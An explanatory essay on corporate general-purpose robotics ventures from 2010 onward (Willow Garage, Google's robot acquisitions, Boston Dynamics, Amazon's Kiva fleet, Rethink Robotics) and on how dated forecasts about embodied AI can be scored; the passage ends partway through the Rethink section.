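# Corporate robotics ventures since 2010 and what they teach about forecasting embodied AI

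## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or a car. Since the early 2010s, large companies such as Google and the Japanese group SoftBank have bought or built robotics groups, hoping to make general-purpose robots that can do many different tasks in places not designed for robots, such as a kitchen or the back room of a shop. Most of those groups were sold, merged or closed before they had a product in wide use. Executives, market analysts and researchers made forecasts with specific dates, many of which have now passed.

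Newer companies are again promising general-purpose robots, this time with skills learned from data. How much the older record should count against them depends on what the earlier forecasters promised and why the earlier ventures ended. Some ended because the robots could not do the work, but others ended because their owners lost interest, quarrelled or ran short of money, and those endings are weak evidence of what a robot can do.

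### Robots around 2010

The typical working robot of 2010 was an arm in a fenced factory cell, repeating movements that an engineer had programmed. It was fast and precise because engineers had removed nearly all uncertainty from its surroundings. *Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara, 2007) describes settings where the arm handles a few known objects, mechanical feeders present each part in the same position, engineers choose the lighting, and people stay out while the arm moves. The paper says that outside such settings, even the most sophisticated robot could not get anyone a glass of water.

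Robots had reached homes by then, but mostly as toys and vacuum cleaners. A robot vacuum cleaner only has to drive over the floor and suck up small debris, so it avoids the hard part, which roboticists call manipulation (grasping, moving and handling objects).

A person on a first visit to a friend's house can fetch a drink from the refrigerator without thinking, although the door, shelves and bottles are unfamiliar. Each unfamiliar thing is a problem for a robot. The bottle may also be behind something else, the light may be poor, and a child or a cat may walk past. Some objects are soft and have no fixed shape. Warehouses that ship mixed goods have similar problems. A jar may lie under a bag of rice, and next week's stock will include things the robot has never handled. In shops, customers also move the goods. In *Mobile Manipulation in Unstructured Environments*, Chitta, Jones and colleagues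 name the difficulties as unknown objects, cluttered workspaces and noisy sensor data.

Much of the shortfall in robots of the time appears to have been in perception and control, where better software might help, rather than in motors and joints. Kemp and colleagues report that these robots could take a drink from a refrigerator or use a power drill when a person controlled them remotely (teleoperation). They inferred that a computer with human-level intelligence could have done much useful work with the robots that already existed. The inference has limits, because most of those robots were slow and undependable even with a person in control, and the available touch sensors were poor.

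The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox, and people often cite it as a reason to expect slow progress in robotics. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it, and that it reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting more than which will stay hard.

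### Willow Garage and its shared software

Much of the optimism of 2010 came from Willow Garage, a company in Menlo Park, California. Scott Hassan founded it in late 2006 to speed up non-military robotics. According to Robohub, a robotics news site, he put impact ahead of return on capital when funding it. Willow Garage built the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, and popularised free software called the Robot Operating System (ROS).

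The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a set of libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. It lets separate programs, such as one that reads a camera and another that plans an arm's path, exchange messages in a standard form, so that one laboratory can use another's programs. ROS was a response to a complaint that two Stanford doctoral students, Eric Berger and his project partner, kept hearing from robotics researchers. According to *The Origin Story of ROS, the Linux of Robotics*, researchers spent 90 percent of their time rewriting existing code and building a test robot, leaving at most 10 percent for anything new. Brian Gerkey, who led the software work at Willow Garage, writes in an article for Red Hat that version 1.0 came out in January 2010.

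That summer Willow Garage lent eleven PR2s to research institutions, free for two years, after receiving 78 proposals. It then put the robot on sale for $400,000. These figures come from a 2014 retrospective in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine by an insider who is warm about the company but frank about what the robot could not do.

The software had limits too. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) explains that the designers of the first ROS did not prioritize security or uninterrupted operation. The software had a single point of failure and had trouble delivering data reliably over Wi-Fi. Laboratories could tolerate these problems, but companies that tried to turn ROS prototypes into products had to build workarounds, and the developers eventually redesigned the system as ROS 2.

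### Five things a forecast can be about

"Robots will fold laundry by 2015" could mean at least five things, and forecasters slide between them.

1. A demonstration: the robot does the task under conditions its makers choose.
2. A paid trial: an outside customer pays to try a few robots for a limited time.
3. Sustained outside use: paying customers outside the maker keep using the robots for real work after the trial ends.
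4. Deployment at scale: many customers in many places use the robots, and the maker can build, install and repair them as a matter of routine.
5. An effect on the economy: the robots do enough work to show up in figures for employment, wages or output.

Folding laundry is a good example because a robot has already done it. In April 2010 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had a prototype PR2 pick towels it had never encountered from a heap, find their corners, fold them and stack them. *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) reports that it succeeded in all 50 trials. This was an advance, because earlier vision software had failed on soft objects. But Pieter Abbeel, who led the work, later said in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) that with the laboratory's two-camera method the robot might need five minutes to find one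 corner, and then had to start again for the second. No laundry would pay for a robot that slow. Fifty successes in a row also do not establish the reliability a business needs, because at 95 percent confidence they are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 percent, or one towel in 17.

Willow Garage's demonstrations showed the same gap. Seven engineers taught a PR2 to play pool in a week, and another week of work produced a robot that fetched beer. An earlier PR2 could open a door, enter a room and plug itself into the wall, but only if the door had no self-closing spring and nothing stood in front of the socket. The IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine retrospective notes that there were no customers for a $400,000 robot that played pool or fetched beer, and so there was little interest in maintaining the code or fixing its shortcomings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has founded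 companies that make vacuum cleaners and warehouse robots, made the general point in the title of a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*.

A paid trial is better evidence than a video, though a customer may pay out of curiosity or for publicity. What the customer does when the trial ends is more informative. The score also depends on which job the forecast named. Research laboratories bought PR2s and kept them for years, so the robot achieved sustained outside use as a research instrument, but it never did so as a household helper.

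The later steps take longer than most forecasts allow. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by Brooks, calls working at scale "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. As an example of slow change across the economy, Narayanan points to factories, which took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. A forecaster can allow for these gaps by giving each milestone its own date. In 2018, Brooks gave three dates for a robot able to get around almost any American home: a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

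### Scoring a claim with a date

A fair score uses the forecast's original wording, because people tend to reinterpret their promises to fit what they can deliver. Brooks has reviewed his 2018 predictions every January, marking each one accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He states in Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that he has never changed the text of the predictions, only the comments beside them.

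Hidden human help causes the most disputes about whether a promise came true. To a passenger, a taxi with nobody at the wheel looks like a promise kept. Brooks counters in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that companies had promised cars that drive themselves, whereas Waymo's cars get instructions from remote staff when they get stuck. Both descriptions are accurate, so the verdict depends on whether the claim was "a taxi ride without a driver in the car", which came true, or "a car that needs no human help", which did not. The same question arises whenever a person watches through the cameras of a robot in a home or factory, so a useful score records the amount of human help as well as the verdict.

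Under strict scoring, a forecast stays open until its date arrives, but Brooks sometimes scores his early. In July 2026 he settled seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028, including one that robots giving elderly people several kinds of physical help would not be in service before 2028. His reasoning is reasonable, since a robot that nobody has yet demonstrated reliably is very unlikely to be in service eighteen months later. But he is scoring his own predictions, and scoring them early ignores surprises that could still prove them wrong. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date has missed if the date passes without the event, though the size of the miss is unknown until the event happens.

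"No earlier than" claims need separate treatment because only an early arrival can refute them. A 2018 prediction that an event will come no earlier than 2036 stays correct even if the event never happens. Brooks acknowledges this about his own predictions of people on Mars, which he now thinks are "wildly optimistic" but still expects to mark "not wrong" when their dates pass. Such a claim deserves the most credit when others were promising the event much sooner, and it is more informative when the same forecaster adds a "by" date. Brooks expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, so he will be wrong if they become generally available before 2030 or are still not generally available by 2040.

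### Measuring the miss

For promises with a specific date, the slip ratio measures lateness by dividing the time an event actually took by the time promised. If a company promises a robot in two years and delivers it in five, the ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. If it has still not arrived after five years, the ratio is at least 2.5, and that minimum rises each month until the robot arrives.

This ratio can mislead in three ways. Restarting the clock whenever a company announces a new date makes one long delay look like several short ones, so the delay has to be measured against the first promised date. Averaging only the robots that arrived understates delays, because the slowest projects have not arrived yet and are left out. Short promises also produce large ratios easily. A robot due in six months that takes a year scores 2, while one due in ten years that takes twelve scores only 1.2, even though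 it is two years late.

Some forecasters give a probability instead of only a date. The usual measure for these forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not, the score for one forecast is (p − o)². A forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who gave a robot an 80 percent chance of appearing by the deadline scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it appears and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50 percent every time gives a score of 0.25.

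Squaring the error rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating the chance worsens the score on average. Company announcements seldom contain probabilities, so the slip ratio suits them better.

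### Base rates, and what a closure proves

A reference class is a set of similar past cases used to forecast a new one, and the base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. In a hypothetical class of 20 robot ventures, two of which reached sustained outside use, the base rate is 10 percent. A forecaster who had given each venture a 10 percent chance would have a Brier score of 0.09, and one who had given each a 60 percent chance would have a score of 0.34.

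Choosing the class is difficult because a company that trains robots on data belongs both among general-purpose robot ventures and among attempts to apply machine learning to old problems, and the two classes may have very different base rates. Narayanan's example is computer vision, which people cited alongside robotics as a hard problem for AI until deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, transformed it around 2012. A base rate drawn in 2011 from decades of disappointing vision research would have been accurate about the past but wrong about the years that followed. Robot parts have changed as well. Brooks's 2025 talk lists cheap cameras from smartphones, motors and batteries from electric scooters, and $3 processors that are more powerful than the main computers of robots built 15 years earlier.

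How to count a closed company depends on the question. A forecast of whether a given firm will deliver on time should count every closure as a failure, since the customer gets no robot either way. If the question is whether the technology can work, a venture that closed over money or management is closer to an unfinished experiment. If eight of the 20 hypothetical ventures closed for those reasons, excluding them gives a technical base rate of two in twelve, about 17 percent, assuming the eight would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest.

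Willow Garage closed after six and a half years without ever selling a household robot, but much of its work survived. By early 2014, according to IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, ROS had become the standard software for academic robots, about 50 PR2s were at work in laboratories, and the companies that former staff had started or joined employed more people than Willow Garage had at its peak of just over 60. One of those companies was selling a remote-presence robot, a wheeled device for video calls that was feasible early because a person steers it. The household robot could not rely on a person to steer it, and the technology it needed fell short.

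Poor management can cause a group to fail while its technology is still developing. Robohub's *Stifled ambitions* (2017) reports that some of the people who left Google's robotics effort, which was built from companies Google bought in 2013, blamed a lack of direction and management. Departing staff have their own reasons for blaming management, and their account does not prove that the robots would have worked. Better evidence would be what the robots could do when work stopped, why customers turned them down, and how much progress others made by continuing with the same approach.

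## Google's robot companies and the resale of Boston Dynamics, 2013–2021

In the second half of 2013, Google bought eight companies, most of which made robots or parts for them, and put them under Andy Rubin, who had run its Android phone software. The new division, called Replicant internally, lasted about two years. By the end of 2018, Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, had sold one of the division's two best-known teams and decided to close the other. Many insiders spoke to reporters, which makes it easier than usual to separate the organisational causes of these outcomes from the technical ones.

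### What Google bought

Rubin set out his plans in a December 2013 interview with The New York Times, which the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2013) reprinted. By then, Google had bought seven companies in six months without announcing any of the purchases. News of the eighth, Boston Dynamics, came ten days later, according to *Google robotics* (Tobe, 2017).

| Company | What it made |
|---|---|
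| Schaft | Two-legged humanoid robots, built by a small team from the University of Tokyo |
| Industrial Perception | Computer vision and robot arms for loading and unloading trucks |
| Meka Robotics | Humanoid robots and arms for university researchers |
| Redwood Robotics | Robot arms for small and medium-sized workshops and factories |
| Bot & Dolly | Robotic camera systems for films such as *Gravity* |
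| Autofuss | Advertising and design, in partnership with Bot & Dolly |
| Holomni | Powered wheels that let a vehicle move in any direction |
| Boston Dynamics | Two-legged and four-legged robots, mostly for the US military |

Boston Dynamics was much older than Google's other robot companies. It began in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Google makes 8 big robotic investments* (Tobe, 2013) reported that the company had more than 80 engineers and scientists and a thriving business in paid research.

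Google did not disclose what it paid. Business Insider's *Google's robot group struggles to fill leadership vacuum* (2015) estimates $50 million to $90 million for the eight companies, and says Rubin made nine purchases in all. That estimate is uncertain. Robohub's *Google puts Boston Dynamics up for sale* (2016) reports guesses for Boston Dynamics alone ranging from $60 million plus stock options to $500 million, and the higher guess is inconsistent with Business Insider's total. If the lower figures are right, the whole collection cost far less than the $775 million Amazon paid in 2012 for Kiva Systems, a single maker of warehouse robots.

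### The plan and its changing targets

Rubin disliked the complexity of the consumer electronics industry and hoped that robotics could avoid it. He told The New York Times that his group would build the hardware, the software and the complete systems so that "one team will be able to understand the whole stack", meaning every layer of the machine from the motors to the programs. An employee told Business Insider that a robot needs excellent software and hardware, so Google looked to buy companies that had done something unusual in one or the other.

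Google could plausibly have combined Holomni's wheels, Redwood's arms and Industrial Perception's cameras into a mobile robot that unloads trucks. But Schaft and Boston Dynamics specialised in legged robots, which that job does not require.

The robots' intended job kept changing. In December 2013 the targets were electronics assembly, then still done mostly by hand, and moving goods from the factory to the customer's door. The robots were not meant for consumers, at least at first. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, had a broader idea of robots that could cook, look after old people or build other machines. By October 2014 Rubin was writing to his staff about a foundation for consumer products. A year later, Business Insider looked into the group and found reports of everything from factory automation to robot assistants.

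Assembly lines and kitchens call for different robots, because engineers can arrange an assembly line to suit a robot, while a kitchen robot has to work in the kitchen as it is. A group that switches from one to the other has to discard part of its work and loses any fixed standard for judging whether its robots are good enough.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The best evidence of what these robots could do comes from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a public contest that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2012 to 2015. DARPA, which funds research for the US military, wanted robots that could work in places too dangerous for people, such as the damaged nuclear plant at Fukushima. Schaft entered its own robot. Boston Dynamics built Atlas, a humanoid that several other teams used, under a DARPA contract worth about $10.9 million.

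Keay (2013), in *Google buys up robotics companies from DRC*, explained Google's purchases mainly by the DARPA Robotics Challenge. DARPA had earlier held races for driverless cars, and Google had built its own car project on the results. Keay argued that DARPA picks problems that might plausibly be solved in ten years, the same period that Rubin asked for.

The first contest with real robots took place in Florida in December 2013. Sixteen teams tried eight tasks: driving a utility vehicle, crossing rubble, clearing debris, opening doors, climbing a ladder, cutting through a wall, closing valves and connecting a hose. The conditions were easy. Teams had half an hour for each task and could reset the robot before the next one, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015). Cables supplied power, tethers caught any robot that fell, and operators were in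 constant contact with their machines.

Schaft won with 27 points out of 32, seven more than the runner-up. It earned full marks on six tasks but only two points out of four on the door task and one out of four on the vehicle task. Three teams scored no points.

After Google bought Schaft, the company gave up its claim to DARPA funding. It withdrew from the competition in 2014, so the best robot of 2013 never faced the harder course. Google had said that it would honour Boston Dynamics' existing military contracts but not seek new ones. According to Business Insider, Schaft's withdrawal gave some people the impression that Google was holding robotics back.

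The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals took place in June 2015 in Pomona, California. Each of the 23 teams had one hour to complete eight tasks. The Robot Report lists them as driving a vehicle, getting out of it, going through a door, opening a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, moving a plug from one socket to another, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. The robots carried their own power, and DARPA deliberately slowed and interrupted their link to the operators.

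Three teams finished. A robot from the South Korean university KAIST took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, an Atlas programmed by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) took about 50 minutes, and one from Carnegie Mellon University took 55. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026), a dissertation from the IHMC laboratory, says a person would need less than five minutes. The second-best robot in the world's leading contest therefore took at least ten times as long as a person would, even with people controlling it closely.

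Doors stopped more robots than any other obstacle. Some robots stood in front of the door for most of their hour, and others fell while opening it or walking through. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, noted that this would be a problem in homes and workplaces, where doorknobs are common. The robots also had trouble walking. The KAIST and Carnegie Mellon robots could switch from legs to wheels or tracks, and the Carnegie Mellon robot was the only one in the contest able to get up after a fall. IHMC's Atlas completed all eight tasks and then fell while waving to the crowd.

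Operators caused some of the trouble. Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018), in *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals*, collected reports from many of the teams and concluded that reducing operator errors was the most efficient way to improve a robot's performance. Their own team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, had worked hard to avoid such errors. It was the only one to try every task without a fall or a physical rescue, according to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*. The scores therefore understate what the robots could do with skilled operators. For a business, though, dependence on skilled operators is itself a defect, because a robot that needs several of them saves no labour.

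In the 18 months between the two rounds, the leading teams went from half an hour per task on a tether to eight tasks in an hour without one. A second article on Robohub warned readers not to be misled by the videos of falling robots, but also said that robots were nowhere near doing such tasks on their own. Both points have held up. In 2026 Calvert was still using doors as the test for a humanoid. His laboratory's newest robot, Alex, can go through one repeatedly and automatically. The laboratory took about five days to set up the first type of door in January and one day to set up a different type in February.

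### Why Replicant broke up

Google announced on 30 October 2014 that Rubin was leaving to start an incubator for hardware companies, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Andy Rubin, former Android chief, leaves Google* reported. He had led the robotics division for about a year and a half. His successor, James Kuffner, was a robotics researcher who had co-founded the division but had little experience developing products. In 2015 Google replaced Kuffner with Jonathan Rosenberg, a company veteran who served as interim head while it looked for someone more suitable.

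Rubin denies that he left a vacuum. "I left after the team was assembled and the strategy was defined," he told Business Insider, adding that three people had volunteered to take over his work. He conceded that the founders of the acquired companies were probably surprised, since he had recruited each of them personally and they saw him as their sponsor. His former staff remembered having a goal, but said that nobody who remained knew how to tie the companies together to reach it. The two accounts are compatible, since a strategy can be clear to the person who devised it but useless to his successors. The repeated changes of target also suggest that this strategy was never very firm.

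The teams worked on unrelated projects, and cooperation was harder because they were spread across the San Francisco area, Massachusetts and Tokyo. A former Google executive told Business Insider that the companies "didn't know or care about each other". Aaron Edsinger, who directed the San Francisco robotics team, tried to develop a cheap four-legged robot with Boston Dynamics but met "a bit of a brick wall", according to documents obtained by Bloomberg and quoted in *Google, Boston Dynamics Part Ways* (Demaitre, 2016). Axios (2017) blamed the eventual sale on tension between Boston Dynamics' engineers and their owner.

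The division also had no agreed product. One team member called its technology "incredible" and said that it only had to commit to a direction. An employee of another acquired company wished Amazon had won the bidding for it, believing that Amazon would already have put the technology to work in a warehouse. That is a disappointed employee's guess, but Amazon at least had work for the robots to do. According to VentureBeat, Alphabet tried to impose some focus in a 2015 restructuring under Ruth Porat, its chief financial officer. Boston Dynamics cut back its experiments, and its engineers had to find a real problem to solve or face reassignment, but they did not find one in time.

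Google's robotics ventures may have failed because the robots were not good enough. *Google Reportedly Selling This High-Profile Robotics Company* (Vanian, 2016) summarises a Bloomberg report that Alphabet's executives had concluded Boston Dynamics was unlikely to have a marketable product within the next few years. The US Marine Corps, a potential customer, had already turned down the company's robots for technical reasons. It tested the LS3, a four-legged machine meant to carry soldiers' loads, and found its petrol engine too loud. Boston Dynamics then built a quieter electric robot, Spot, but it could not carry enough or act independently enough to help troops.

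Alphabet had also become less willing to wait. Rubin had asked for ten years, but about two years later Rosenberg was telling staff that the company could not put around 30 percent of its resources into projects that would take that long. The technology needed a long time to develop, but Alphabet chose to stop waiting, and a more patient owner could have chosen differently.

Worries about Google's image probably mattered least. Videos of Boston Dynamics' robots were popular but unsettling. Courtney Hohne, a Google spokesperson, wrote in an internal email that people were starting to call the robots terrifying and to say they would take human jobs. The email shows that the communications staff were uncomfortable, but not that their discomfort was the deciding reason for the sale. If the robots had been profitable, Google would have had good reason to tolerate some alarming publicity.

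### Did the purchases hold robotics back?

In late 2015 the remaining teams moved into X, Alphabet's laboratory for long-shot projects. By 2017 some observers thought that Google had damaged the whole field. Bloomberg Businessweek, as quoted by Tobe, wrote that none of the acquired companies had robots in use outside Alphabet's offices and that many of the field's brightest people had been "trapped in a time capsule". Google's stock options typically took four years to vest, which gave founders a strong reason to stay even when their projects had stalled. A former Boston Dynamics employee told Business Insider they had heard from people inside Google who were frustrated that secrecy had replaced an open culture.

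In December 2013, Brian Gerkey, who had led Willow Garage's software work, predicted that Google's example would bring other investors into robotics. Tobe harshly criticizes Google's management but thinks Gerkey was right, and describes exponential growth in investment and acquisitions from 2015 to 2017. David Cann, who ran a company that made remote-presence robots, remembered the period after Google's purchases as a "frenzy". The roboticist Daniel Theobald, replying to Tobe's article, judged that Google had made a strong net contribution.

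Google's purchases could have both wasted engineers' time and drawn investment into robotics, since these effects fell mostly on different companies. Investment did rise after the purchases, but it is hard to credit Google with the rise because Amazon had bought Kiva the year before and deep learning was attracting money to many fields. The lost time is easier to trace and to bound. In the worst case, Rubin's engineers, who numbered about 300 by Demaitre's figure, lost around four years each. Many then took their skills elsewhere, as Kuffner did when he joined the Toyota Research Institute in 2016. If the critics are right, some of the slow progress of these years was due to misused talent, and a forecaster who attributes all of it to technical difficulty will be a little too pessimistic.

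### Schaft closes and Boston Dynamics is resold

By March 2016, Alphabet was trying to sell Boston Dynamics. In June 2017 SoftBank, which already sold a humanoid called Pepper, agreed to buy both Boston Dynamics and Schaft. Fortune reported the deal in *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017). The companies did not disclose the terms. The online magazine Input later put the price of Boston Dynamics at $100 million, but that figure is unconfirmed.

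SoftBank withdrew from its purchase of Schaft, and late in 2018 Alphabet confirmed that it would close the team. VentureBeat insisted that the failure was not technical, pointing to Schaft's 2013 victory and its unusually powerful actuators, which move a robot's joints. MIT Technology Review thought that the struggles of every robot in the 2015 finals showed how far two-legged machines were from commercial use, and that universities were a better home for such research. MIT Technology Review has the stronger case about Schaft's prospects as a product, because beating rivals under gentle conditions is some way from being useful to a customer. But the closure is weak evidence of how far the design could have gone, because no new owner carried on the work.

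Boston Dynamics did get a new owner, which makes it close to a test case. SoftBank completed its purchase of the company in February 2018, according to SoftBank Group's *Sale of Shares in Subsidiary Boston Dynamics, Inc* (2020), which also contains the company's accounts.

| Year ending | Sales | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | $1 million | $63 million |
| March 2020 | $2 million | $103 million |

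Shareholders' equity rose by $83 million in the second of those years despite the $103 million loss, which implies that SoftBank put in roughly $186 million of new capital. That one year of funding exceeded the reported price of buying the company.

Boston Dynamics began selling its first commercial product in June 2020. This was Spot, a descendant of the quiet four-legged robot that the Marines had found no use for. SoftBank Group's *Hyundai Motor Group to Acquire Controlling Interest in Boston Dynamics* (2020) reports that the company had sold hundreds by December to power utilities, builders, manufacturers, mines and oil and gas companies. Boston Dynamics (2021) said that hundreds were in operation the following June, which suggests that many customers had moved past the trial stage. Spot could walk around an industrial site and inspect equipment, but it had no arm until 2021. The first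 successful product from any of Rubin's purchases therefore avoided manipulation almost entirely, much as a robot vacuum cleaner does.

Alphabet's executives were therefore about right in 2016. Even with an owner willing to lose $100 million a year, Boston Dynamics needed four more years to produce something it could sell in quantity, and better management at Google could hardly have produced it by 2016. But a forecaster who took the 2017 sale as proof that legged robots would not find customers would have been wrong within three years.

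SoftBank agreed in December 2020, soon after Spot's launch, to resell control of the company to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Hyundai Motor Group (2021) announced on 21 June 2021 that the deal was complete. Hyundai and its chairman, Euisun Chung, took 80 percent and SoftBank kept 20. Chung's own stake was 20 percent (Lee, *Hyundai Motor Completes Acquisition of Global Robotics Company 'Boston Dynamics'*), and three Hyundai companies divided the rest of the 80 percent.

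The sale price was confidential. *It's official* (Crowe, 2020) reported about $880 million, which is simply 80 percent of the $1.1 billion valuation. SoftBank Group's published share counts show that Hyundai bought about 52 percent of the company from SoftBank and received the other 28 percent as new shares. At that valuation, about $570 million would have gone to SoftBank and about $310 million to Boston Dynamics itself. SoftBank probably made a profit, but a much smaller one than the rise from $100 million to $1.1 billion suggests, because it had paid for years of losses in between. Boston Dynamics' last published annual sales were only $2 million, so the price reflected what Hyundai hoped the robots would become.

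### Scoring the forecasts

"We need enough runway and a 10-year vision," Rubin said in December 2013. He was asking for time more than making a forecast, and because he named no product, no outcome could strictly refute his statement. If it meant that Google would be selling robots for factories or deliveries by December 2023, it was wrong. Alphabet closed Everyday Robots, the X project that followed Replicant, earlier that year.

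He also said in that interview that hardware problems such as moving hands and arms had been solved, and that breakthroughs were still needed in software and sensors, according to The Next Web's *What's Android creator Andy Rubin's next big Google project?* (2013). His view of software and sensors was a good forecast, as shown by the robots that stalled in front of doors in 2015. His claim about hardware was premature for hands, since Brooks does not expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030.

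Rubin's farewell email of October 2014 is much easier to score. He told his staff that they were well on the way to their first products, and that before 2020 they would "launch a suite of 1.0 products" on which later consumer robots would build. The prediction was wrong as worded, because the division had dissolved by the deadline without launching anything.

A generous scorer might count Spot, because it came from a company that Rubin had bought. Spot went on sale about 68 months after the email, and the promise allowed 62, so the slip ratio is 1.1, which is remarkably low for robotics. But Spot was a single product for industrial sites, and SoftBank owned Boston Dynamics by then. Rubin judged fairly well how long it would take to turn a walking robot into a product, but he was wrong about how many products there would be, who would buy them and whether Google would wait.

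Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA contest, expected it to bring advances that were then 10 to 15 years away into practical use. He gave no new date, so his forecast can't be scored exactly. Without the contest, those advances should have arrived between 2025 and 2030. If the contest had sped them up by much, disaster crews would have had such robots well before 2026, but that year a leading laboratory was still working on how robots handle doors.

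By 2017 Alphabet was talking about much longer timescales. In *Inside Robotics at X*, Hans Peter Brøndmo (2017), who led the robotics work at X, described the robots of the day as mostly special-purpose machines that only experts could program. He wrote that for many uses of robots the "final" answer "could be decades away". He did not rule out earlier products, and he expected companies to try many approaches in the meantime. His forecast is still open, and it will be hard to refute because he wrote "could".

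## Robots sold for one job and robots sold as helpers, 2012–2025

While Google's robotics teams were still looking for a product, other companies were selling robots. Some sold a machine for a single job, such as carrying shelves or vacuuming floors, while others sold a helper and expected buyers to find uses for it. Whitton (2018) argued in *Whiz robot from SoftBank arrives as Pepper renewals lag* that companies were far more likely to succeed by building around one particular use. His examples were Kiva Systems, which made warehouse robots, and iRobot, which made robot vacuum cleaners, though iRobot was bankrupt by 2025.

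### Kiva and Amazon's warehouse fleet

When Amazon agreed to buy Kiva for $775 million in March 2012, Kiva had been developing its system for ten years and already had the kind of customers that Google's robot companies mostly lacked. Chain Store Age's *Amazon to buy Kiva Systems for $775 million* (2012) lists Gap, Staples, Office Depot and Walgreens among Kiva's customers.

Kiva's robots brought shelves to warehouse workers, who would otherwise have walked the aisles to collect goods. A flat robot drives under a free-standing set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the item. The robot reads coded markers on the floor to find its position, a central computer plans the routes, and people stay out of the area while the robots are moving.

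This arrangement removes most of the problems that defeated household robots, because the robot only has to lift a standard frame from below. The worker at the station handles the goods, so the robot never has to recognise or grasp them.

After the purchase, Amazon stopped offering the system to other retailers and built robots for its own warehouses. It had about 15,000 at the end of 2014 and 750,000 in 2023. *Amazon's relentless march towards total global roboticization* (Francis, 2025) reported that the fleet had reached 1 million. Amazon also improved the robots; its Hercules model, introduced in 2017, lifts about 567 kilograms and has half as many parts as its predecessor.

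Very few of Amazon's robots can pick anything up. In October 2026, Scott Dresser, who runs the company's robotics business, said the fleet still numbered more than 1 million, most of it for moving and transport, with only several thousand arms that handle goods or packages. This is the latest official count, and it comes from an interview relayed by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

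This contrast is better evidence than a comparison between companies, because the owner, the budget and the buildings are the same. It still somewhat exaggerates the technical gap. Many shelf carriers serve each workstation, so Amazon would need fewer arms than carriers even if the arms worked perfectly. Amazon also started later with arms. In 2021 it began testing Robin, which lifts sealed packages off a conveyor belt with suction cups, according to *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

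Even so, results from the arms suggest that the technical gap is real. Robin succeeded in 93.73 percent of its grasps with a machine-learning model, compared with 92.28 percent with the best conventional method. A newer arm, Vulcan, has the harder job of reaching into crowded shelves for loose goods. Between January and March 2025, it extracted the item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 percent, according to 虎嗅网. It made no attempt on about 19.4 percent of requests because its software could not find a workable plan, and a person took over. If both rates cover the same set of requests, Vulcan completed about 73 percent of them. Each failure can force the warehouse to move the whole shelf an extra time.

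Amazon has also abandoned an arm system quickly. It announced Blue Jay, which coordinates several arms, in October 2025. By 25 February 2026 it had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology*. Amazon still expects to more than double its number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

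### Rethink Robotics and the cost of a soft arm

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, started Rethink Robotics with Ann Whittaker in 2008. Its first robot, Baxter, had two arms and a face on a screen, and cost $22,000. In its launch announcement of September 2012, which Hizook published alongside an interview with Brooks, Rethink promised that a factory could have Baxter working within an hour of unpacking it and that a low-skilled worker could teach it a task in less than 30 minutes.

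To teach Baxter, a worker took hold of its arm, moved it over an object and closed the gripper. The software detected the force on the gripper and recorded a grasp. When Baxter repeated the task, it checked that it was holding something before continuing, whereas a conventional industrial robot would have carried on with an empty gripper. Brooks said in the World Economic Forum's *The robot that learns on the job* (2013) that this training could be worthwhile even for a task lasting an hour or two.

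Baxter's main weakness was in its joints. In most industrial arms, the motor turns the joint through stiff gears. Rethink put a spring between the gears and the joint, a design called a series elastic actuator. The spring softened any collision with a person, and the robot could measure how hard it was pushing from how far the spring had stretched. The design also let Rethink use cheaper motors and gears. But a springy arm is hard to position precisely, especially at speed. ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* explains that the software needed to compensate was expensive, and that Rethink could not remove the springs without designing a new robot.

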